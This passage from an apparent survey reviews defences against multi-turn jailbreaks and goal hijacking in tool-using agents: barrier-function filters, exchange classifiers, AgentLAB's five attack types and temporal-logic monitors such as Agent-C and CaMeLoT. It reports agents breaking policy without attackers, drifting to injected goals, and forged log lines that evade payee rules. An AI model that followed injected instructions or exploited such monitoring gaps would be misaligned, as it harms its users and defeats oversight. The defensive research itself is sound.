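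The same attack program had produced TurnGate's training data. TurnGate also reduced the success rate of a different attack program, but by less. It missed many attacks on subjects outside its training data: 50% of the cybersecurity attacks after training only on chemistry, and 41% of the chemistry attacks after training only on cybersecurity.

### Keeping the dialogue in a safe set

TurnGate acts when a reply would complete the harm. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) describes a method meant to keep the conversation away from the point where such a reply becomes possible. The idea comes from control theory, where engineers use a barrier function to keep a machine within a safe range of states.

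The state x is a list of 768 numbers, and a neural network f updates it after each user message, whose embedding is u:

x(k) = f(x(k − 1), u(k))

A second network estimates how a judge would score the model's reply and calculates

h = probability of the unsafe score − probability of the likeliest safe score

If the unsafe score has a probability of 35% and the most likely safe score has a probability of 40%, h is −0.05. A positive h means that the network predicts an unsafe reply.

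The neural barrier function φ(x) is the largest value of h over all the messages that a user could reasonably send next, plus a safety margin η. A state belongs to the safe set if φ(x) is below zero, so that none of those messages would produce an unsafe reply. Hu and colleagues prove that the dialogue stays safe if two conditions hold at every turn:

- The current state is in the safe set.
- Every reasonable next message leads to another state in the safe set.

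In the lock conversation, a detailed first answer could violate the first condition without containing anything harmful, if a request to rewrite it as steps would be enough to complete the harm.

The filter that Hu and colleagues built calculates h only for the message the user has sent, without searching through other possible messages. It blocks the message if h + η is zero or more. To connect the filter with the theorem, they assume that the attacker always sends the most harmful message available, judged by both the current turn and the next. If that message passes, every other one would too.

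Real attackers don't have to behave this way, and the networks only approximate the conversation and the judge. The theorem therefore applies to an idealised model of the dialogue and doesn't guarantee that a deployed chatbot will stay safe. SpecGuard's theorem is conditional too, but its automata run exactly the check the theorem describes.

Hu and colleagues trained the networks on three kinds of multi-turn attack against GPT-3.5 Turbo, with GPT-4o providing the scores. On GPT-4o, the filter reduced ActorAttack's success rate from 60.0% to 3.5% and Crescendo's from 56.5% to 26.0%. The model's refusal rate on XSTest questions rose from 0.4% to 2.6%.

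Those results use a margin of 0.001, and the tests on Llama 3 8B show how much depends on that small number.

| Llama 3 8B | ActorAttack success | Crescendo success | XSTest refusals | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 42.5% | 45.0% | 7.8% | 66.0 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 7.0% | 26.5% | 21.7% | 63.3 |
| Barrier, margin 0 | 12.0% | 36.0% | 8.7% | 64.5 |
| Barrier, margin 0.001 | 4.0% | 18.0% | 9.6% | 46.7 |

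Without a margin, the barrier stops fewer of these attacks than ordinary fine-tuning does. Adding the margin makes it stop more, but the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, drops by almost 20 points because the filter blocks many questions that have no conversation before them. The XSTest score hardly changes, so an operator who measured false positives only with XSTest would think the margin added almost none.

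The filter also generalised to some extent, reducing ActorAttack's success on Llama to 17.5% even when trained without that attack. Hu and colleagues warn that attackers may find ways around the barrier, but their main experiments don't include an attacker who optimises against it. *BarrierSteer* (2026), which also steers models with a learned barrier, tests an attack that explicitly optimises against the defended model. Stronger steering often improved robustness in that test.

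### Anthropic's classifiers for whole exchanges

The first version of Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) checked inputs and outputs with separate classifiers, both trained on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of permitted and harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that examining outputs in isolation left vulnerabilities, and introduces exchange classifiers, which judge each reply in the context of the full conversation. In the lock example, an exchange classifier would judge the steps together with the earlier remark about the neighbour.

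Reading the full context for every reply takes a lot of compute, so Anthropic uses two stages. Lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more compute. The system also includes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. The model has already processed the conversation when it writes a reply, so a probe can reuse that work instead of starting from the text. Perez and Sharma report that the complete system uses one-fortieth as much compute as their baseline exchange classifier.

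The system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. This figure includes correct refusals, so the share of traffic refused by mistake can't be higher. DeepContext's false-positive rate was about 70 times as high, but it was measured on a test set, while Perez and Sharma's figure comes from real use.

Human red teams spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found an attack that elicited answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. This is a more demanding test than recorded conversations because people can change their approach after every failure. However, the result only concerns universal jailbreaks. An attack that worked on three of the eight questions wouldn't contradict it, but could still do harm. The developer also ran the evaluation itself.

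### Learned and written states

Detectors that use embeddings or language models should handle paraphrases better than SpecGuard's matchers. The matchers would probably miss the plan to "look round" the neighbour's flat, but an embedding can place that phrase near other ways of announcing a burglary.

That advantage comes from how a detector reads the text, not from how it stores the history, so a written rule could have it too if a language model supplied the propositions, as in TRAC. A learned state can also respond to combinations that nobody wrote a rule for, such as a user collecting every part of a harmful answer without ever stating a purpose. TurnGate's results suggest that this ability transfers only partly from one subject to another.

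Written rules are easier to examine after an alarm, because SpecGuard's witness lists the rule and the passages behind it. A CUSUM detector can show that turns 2 and 4 of the lock conversation added 2.30 and 2.70 to the total, but not what was wrong with them. A reviewer can read THRD's three judgements separately and at least see whether the message, the history or the last reply caused the refusal. A TurnGate alarm refers to a specific event, so an expert can check whether the answers so far were sufficient.

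DeepContext is the hardest of these detectors to examine. Albrethsen and colleagues describe its hidden state as a "compact, mathematical audit trail" of the user's intent. The hidden state may help an analyst find similar conversations, but a user who disputes an alarm can't identify which of its thousands of numbers is wrong.

The same difference affects how an operator can correct mistakes. If a labeller mistakes a novelist's fictional burglary for her own plan, the operator can delete *goal* from the trace and run the automaton again. In DeepContext, the mistake is spread across the hidden state and mixed with everything else she has said, so the operator can reset the whole state or retrain the network.

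Scores, unlike rules, have a threshold that an operator can raise the same day if there are too many alarms. Raising it lets through more of every kind of attack, though, and Hu and colleagues' margin shows how abruptly such a setting can change the results. Anthropic's method falls between rules and scores. Its constitution is a written policy that people can read and edit, but an edit takes effect only after Anthropic generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

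Operators can combine scores with rules. *HRGuard* (2026), a gate against manipulation through personal relationships, intervenes if the current turn's score, the cumulative score or a hard trigger reaches its limit. On Llama 3.2 3B, the hard trigger alone intervened in 45.5% of conversations and the full gate in 49.5%. The cumulative score made almost no difference, because the attackers' individual messages already scored well above the limit. These figures are estimates from existing conversations, and the attacks were too blatant to show how well a combination would work against subtle ones.

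Albrethsen and colleagues propose adding state machines to DeepContext, partly to reduce false alarms when users ask for complicated technical operations. A state machine would be more obviously useful in TurnGate. The attacker used against TurnGate succeeded more often mainly by trying again after a block, and a past-time rule can end a conversation after the third block. The count of blocks would have to persist when the user goes back and edits an earlier message, because the attack program used such edits to avoid the consequences of being caught.

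## Gradual goal hijacking in agents that use tools

A jailbroken chatbot produces text, but a hijacked agent can also delete files, send money and change records. Consider an agent that tidies a company's shared drive and can list, read, move and delete files. It can end up pursuing a different goal in three ways:

- The user persuades it over several turns, for example to treat a colleague's project folder as clutter.
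- It reads material that contains hidden instructions. A document on the drive may include text written for the agent rather than for people, a technique called indirect prompt injection.
- It drifts without an attacker. After a long clean-up, it may treat free space as the goal and delete files that people still need.

In all three cases the log ends with the same call, which deletes the project folder, but the cases differ in whom the monitor can trust. Asking the user to approve deletions can help against hidden instructions and drift, because the user doesn't want to lose the folder. If the user is the attacker, they will approve the deletion, so the approval has to come from the folder's owner instead.

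### AgentLAB's five kinds of attack

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated environments, including office software, banking and a web shop. In some tasks the attacker is the user, and in others the attacker controls material the agent reads. An attack counts as successful only if the agent fully achieves the malicious objective.

| Kind of attack | What the attacker controls | What happens to the agent | Success, GPT-5.1 | Success, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
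|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | The user's messages | It accepts a task that it would refuse if asked directly | 59.8% | 27.2% |
| Tool chaining | The user's messages | It makes harmless-looking calls that add up to a harmful task | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Objective drifting | Material the agent reads | It replaces its goal with another | 73.7% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | Material the agent reads | It does the user's task and the attacker's as well | 21.5% | 0.0% |
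| Memory poisoning | Material the agent stores | A false memory later leads it to accept a harmful task | 51.3% | 38.8% |

Tool chaining was the most successful attack on all six models tested. Checking calls one at a time is also least useful against this attack.

The five rates for GPT-5.1 average 60.2%, but the paper gives an overall rate of 69.9% and describes it as about 70%. For the other five models, the overall rate matches the simple average, so 69.9% is probably a mistake.

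Despite its name, objective drifting involves an attacker. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work on goal drift and say the attack exploits this weakness. Their success rates can't show how often agents drift without an attacker.

They also compared gradual task injection with a single injected message. With gradual injection, the success rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. It stayed at zero on Claude. As with jailbreaks of chatbots, the gradual attacker had more attempts and could adapt, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradualness.

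Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single attacks don't transfer reliably to long ones. Their evidence is strong for tool chaining, where at least 46.7% of attacks succeeded against each of the two defences they tried. Their results for hidden instructions are better than the conclusion suggests. On GPT-4o, a small classifier that looks for instructions in retrieved material reduced the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7%, and of objective drifting from 79.2% to 13.3%. The comparison measures only attack success, not how often the classifier flags harmless documents.

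### Approval for one object, with a time limit

A monitor for the shared drive could require approval before any irreversible action. The approval must be for the object in question, because permission to delete last year's invoices shouldn't cover the project folder. Like the first-order rule about separate goals in a conversation, this rule needs a variable:

G ∀x (deletes(x) → O approved(x))

Whenever the agent deletes an object x, someone must have approved the deletion of x in the same step or earlier. In metric first-order temporal logic, the operator can also require a recent approval:

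G ∀x (deletes(x) → O≤24h approved(x))

The table runs three versions of the rule over a short log. The loosest version accepts an approval for any object.

| Hour | Event | Any approval | Approval for this object | Approval for this object within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user approves deleting the invoices | – | – | – |
| 2 | The agent deletes the project folder | allowed | violation | violation |
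| 12 | The agent deletes the invoices | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 20 | The user approves deleting the old photos | – | – | – |
| 50 | The agent deletes the old photos | allowed | allowed | violation |

At hour 50 the approval is 30 hours old, and someone may have added new pictures since then. Expiry makes the monitor stricter here, as it does with the claim to have a key.

The rule lets an agent reuse an approval. This matters little for deletions, but it is a serious problem for payments because one approval would cover any number of payments to the same person within 24 hours. To prevent this, the operator could tie each approval to an amount and give it a number that only one payment may use.

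### Why tool calls are easier to label

A tool call such as delete(file = "budget.xls") contains the action and the object in a fixed format, unlike the remark about looking round a flat. Ordinary code can therefore usually turn the call into the proposition deletes(budget.xls).

The code still needs a way to identify which tools delete things. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* classifies tools by words in their names, such as "remove" or "purge". Its labels matched human labels for 47 of 54 tools.

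One of its early mistakes shows how such labelling can fail. The researchers had listed "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval. The program searched for those letters anywhere in a tool's name and found them in "slack". It therefore counted 595 calls that added or removed Slack users as approvals, and each one silenced every later alarm in its run. Because the error was in a list of words, the researchers could find it and fix it for every run at once. The correction raised the detection rate in the Slack tasks from 40.3% to 63.9%.

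A tool's name also doesn't show what text passes through the tool, so a call that sends an email gets the same label whether the message is a lunch invitation or a list of passwords. The study's rules barely separated unsafe records from safe ones on R-Judge, a set of agent records in which the harm is often in the text. They flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones.

### Replaying recorded attacks

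The main experiment in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* uses five general rules. Each requires approval before one type of risky action: destroying something, switching off a protection, making a payment, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The researchers did not run any agents themselves. They checked recorded runs against the rules with MonPoly, an existing monitor for metric first-order logic.

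The runs came mainly from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo tests agents against instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material. STAC contains only attacks, each a chain of harmless-looking tool calls that ends in a harmful one.

| | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
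| STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) | none in the set |

Three other monitors, including one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number of STAC chains, so the checking step is probably sound.

The study doesn't report precision, but it can be estimated from the study's counts. Of the 1,390 alarms on successful attacks and harmless AgentDojo runs, 97.4% were correct. Precision is this high only because the set contains almost 16 successful attacks for each harmless run. The rules also flagged 938 failed attacks, and counting those alarms as false lowers precision to 58.2%. If one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about 0.24% of alarms would be correct. The researchers recommend using the general rules to sort runs for human review, not to block calls.

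A rule raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks. Early alarms could help prevent attacks, but some of these may have come from calls that belonged to the user's own task, since the same rules also flagged almost a third of the harmless runs.

### What the logs leave out

No AgentDojo run contains an approval of a particular action, because the user sends one message at the start and the agent then works alone. Every rule of the form "no deletion without approval" therefore becomes "no deletion". The researchers acknowledge that a list of risky verbs would have produced the same verdicts.

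The effect is clearest in the banking tasks, where both the attackers and the users want the agent to send money. The rules flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks there, but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

| Share of runs that record | AgentDojo | STAC |
|---|---|---|
| An explicit approval step | 0% | 1.2% |
| The recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% |
| The object of the action | 36.4% | 34.2% |
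| The time of each event | 0% | 0% |

Reading the logs better doesn't solve the problem. Words that grant permission appear in the users' messages in 8.1% of the STAC chains, but before the harmful step in only 0.6%.

They ran the same search on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask the user before changing a record, and found permission before the change in 52.5% of the 1,980 runs. Approvals therefore do appear when the test lets users give them, but τ-bench contains no attacks.

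As a result, nobody has yet tested the rule about approval for a particular object on recorded attacks. The time limits are even further from being tested on real attacks, because the researchers had to write their own logs. In one log, MonPoly allowed a data export 12 hours after the user's consent and flagged another 48 hours after it. This shows that MonPoly applies the time limit correctly, but not that old approvals contribute to real attacks.

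For future benchmarks, the study proposes twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object, the source of the data, and a number that links an action to its approval. It adds that an approval field will stay empty if the user never gets a turn to approve anything.

### When an attacker writes the history

AgentDojo does record enough to test a rule about payees. In one pair of banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the transaction history. In the attack, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email. A rule can separate the two:

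G ∀p (pays(p) → O known(p))

Here known(p) is true when p has appeared as the sender or recipient in an account record.

The rule that flagged every payment caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks and flagged 11 of 25 harmless runs. The rule about known payees caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged six of the harmless runs. With so few harmless runs, the drop in false alarms could be chance, but the second rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs by various models. It couldn't add any, because it only exempts some of the payments that the first rule flags.

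The exemption relies on the log, and an attacker can write into part of the log. The researchers took the 403 attacks that the payee rule had caught and added one line to what the agent had read, naming the attacker's account in the format of an account record. The monitor then treated the account as known in 94.0% of the runs. A similar rule about email recipients failed in 99.0% of 203 runs. In both tests, the forged line only had to cause an error in the code that labels the trace, not in a model.

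The fix is to treat an account as known only if it appears in the result of a lookup that the agent itself made. This excludes planted lines, because they are not lookup results. With this change, none of the forgeries worked, and the numbers of detected attacks and false alarms stayed the same. A benchmark without forged records would therefore have shown no difference between the vulnerable rule and the repaired one.

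The repair doesn't help if the attacker controls the tool that answers the lookup or can forge a matching lookup call. A genuine record also doesn't prove that a payee is honest, because a fraudster who has dealt with the user before is in the transaction history too.

Richer rules are more exposed to forged histories. A ban on all payments depends only on the call itself, so a forged history can't get around it. But if a rule excuses a payment because of an approval, a known payee or a recent date, an attacker could fake that evidence. The operator therefore needs to know who can write each entry that an exemption depends on.

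### Agent-C

MonPoly checked finished runs. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which prevents forbidden calls from running. Under one of its rules, a retail agent can open an order only after it has identified the user and only if the order belongs to that user. The ownership information comes from the shop's database, so the rule doesn't depend on what the user claims.

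For every call that the model proposes, Agent-C

1. adds the call to a copy of the trace
2. looks up any database values that the rules mention
3. asks a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy a formula, whether any continuation of this trace could satisfy all the rules
4. runs the call if the answer is yes, and otherwise discards it and has the model try again

With open-weight models, Agent-C is built into text generation. It can go back to the start of a rejected call, or to a single argument of the wrong type, without processing the whole prompt again. The providers of Claude and GPT-5 don't give the access this requires, so for those models Agent-C waits for a complete call, checks it, and prompts the model again if it rejects the call. In both cases, Agent-C checks the call before it runs.

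Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through keeps the trace compliant. A rule that requires a future action is harder to enforce. For example, if the agent must close every file it opens, Agent-C lets it open a file because a later call can still close it. Agent-C can refuse to treat the run as safely finished while the file is open, but it can't make the model close the file.

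The tests used τ-bench's 165 retail and airline tasks and 34 adversarial tasks in which the user wants something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, average conformance, the share of runs without a violation, rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Claude followed the rules in 93.0% of the ordinary retail tasks but in only 23.5% of the adversarial ones.

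The next table covers the ordinary tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| | Conformance without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

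Both models broke the airline policy in almost a third of the tasks, although nobody was attacking them. These violations may not be drift, since an agent can break a rule in its first call, but they show that there are violations for a monitor to catch even when users are honest.

### What 100% conformance leaves out

Conformance doesn't measure whether an agent completes its tasks. An agent that never calls a tool conforms perfectly, and Claude with Agent-C still failed to complete more than half of the airline tasks.

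Blocking unsafe actions can make an agent less useful. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which guards blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. They call this the "verifier tax" and point out that it rests on a single study. With Agent-C, by contrast, completion rose in all four rows of the table. In the same experiments, however, a language-model judge called DynaGuard reduced the open model Qwen3-32B's completion of retail tasks from 25.5% to 9.6%. The verifier tax may therefore depend on how accurate the guard is and how it helps the agent recover.

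Conformance also means satisfying the formula, which may differ from the policy. The retail policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The paper's formula, which Kamath and colleagues call a faithful translation, accepts any payment method whose name contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card exists or who owns it, although the refund tool might.

Approvals have a similar weakness. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that records the user's approval in the trace for actions that require it. If the model misreads "let me think about it" as a yes and calls this tool, the rule is satisfied even though the user never agreed. The trace would be more trustworthy if the chat interface recorded the approval when the user pressed a button.

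### CaMeLoT

MonPoly and Agent-C handle calls one at a time. *CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before the first call. It can do this because it extends CaMeL, a defence against hidden instructions that makes the agent write its plan in advance.

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives the user's request and writes the plan as a short program, without seeing any untrusted material. The other reads emails and documents but can't call tools. CaMeL also records where each value came from, and checks this record whenever the plan calls a tool.

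CaMeLoT turns the plan into a state machine with a branch for each "if" and a loop for each repetition, then searches every path for a violation. Its rules use computation tree logic (CTL), which has operators for "on every path" (A) and "on some path" (E). For a security team's agent, one of them is

AG(opens ticket → AF closes ticket)

A rule can require that, on every path, the agent eventually closes any ticket it opens. A monitor can't report a violation of this rule during the run, but CaMeLoT can reject a plan that breaks it before the run starts, because the plan contains every possible path. It then gives the planning model a path that breaks the rule and asks for a new plan.

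Some facts aren't available that early, such as who will have access to a file when the agent shares it. CaMeLoT leaves CaMeL to handle access, and treats a value as untrusted if its source is unclear. This can block harmless plans. For example, if a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in a chat channel and write to him, the address comes from untrusted material, so a rule that requires a trusted recipient rejects the plan.

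CaMeL and CaMeLoT each ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without any attacks. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. In the other 75, the systems agreed 59 times, with both allowing the plan in 42 cases and both blocking it in 17. Two systems that blocked as often as these did, but decided independently, would agree in about 42 of the 75 cases. The agreement is therefore better than chance, but it provides little evidence about security. All the tasks were legitimate, so each of the 17 shared refusals blocked an honest user's request.

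CaMeLoT can also derive rules from the user's request. A language model chooses from ten typed forms, such as "b only after a", and fills in the tool names. Ordinary code then rejects unknown names and writes the formula. The researchers compared this with models that wrote CTL themselves, counting a task as clean if every formula was valid and every name in it existed.

| Method | Clean tasks out of 97 |
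|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, typed forms | 97 |

For Haiku, the only model tested both ways, the typed forms made a difference of one task. They might help the weakest model much more, but that model wasn't part of the comparison. Even with typed forms, Haiku's formulas were valid but didn't exactly match the set of required actions in 12 of the 97 tasks.

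### Several agents without a common order

All of these rules assume a single list of events. Suppose two agents share the work on the company drive, a coordinator that talks to the user and a cleaner that deletes files.

| Position in the log | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coordinator | The user approves deleting the invoices |
| 2 | Cleaner | It deletes the invoices |
| 3 | Cleaner | It receives the coordinator's message about the approval |

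The log satisfies the approval rule because the approval, at position 1, comes before the deletion, at position 2. But the approval hadn't reached the cleaner when it deleted the files. The cleaner broke its procedure and satisfied the rule only by luck, and next time the user might refuse.

Bollig's Causal Past Logic addresses this problem by defining rules over the events that could have influenced a decision instead of over positions in a log. An event is in an agent's causal past if it happened earlier at that agent, or if news of it has reached the agent through a message or chain of messages. At position 2, the approval isn't yet in the cleaner's causal past, so a rule that requires it to be there fails. If the message had arrived before the deletion, the rule would hold.

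When no message connects two events, their order in the log may depend only on which agent's record arrived first. A rule that depends on log order could then give different verdicts on the same run.

The causal past isn't always the right choice. If the user withdraws his approval and the cleaner deletes the files before it receives the withdrawal, the cleaner has followed its rules, but the user still loses files he wanted to keep. To prevent this, the operator needs a central check immediately before each deletion, which makes the agents wait for one another.

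### Permitted steps towards the wrong goal

An agent can follow every rule about approvals and the order of its actions and still serve the wrong goal. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user tells a shopping agent to prefer cheap products, but text on the product pages gradually leads it to choose by brand instead. The agent still searches, opens a few pages and buys something, as it would have without that text. If the user approves the purchase without comparing prices, the agent also has genuine approval.

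A rule can catch this only if it includes the goal:

G ∀x (buys(x) → ¬∃y (O offered(y) ∧ suitable(y) ∧ cheaper(y, x)))

The agent must not buy x if it has already seen a suitable product y that costs less. Ordinary code can compare the prices, but deciding whether y is suitable may take as much interpretation as a sentence in a conversation. For a request such as "find my mother a nice present", almost the whole rule would consist of such judgements.

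To include the goal, *CaMeLoT* derives rules from the user's request, but these rules can leave out much of what the user asked for. In one of its examples, a user asks the agent to check his bank transactions and to change his password if something looks suspicious. The resulting formula requires only that changing the password remains possible on some path after the check, so a plan that changes the password whatever the agent finds would also pass. A stricter formula wouldn't help by itself, because CaMeLoT's state machine records that the plan branches but not the condition for taking each branch.
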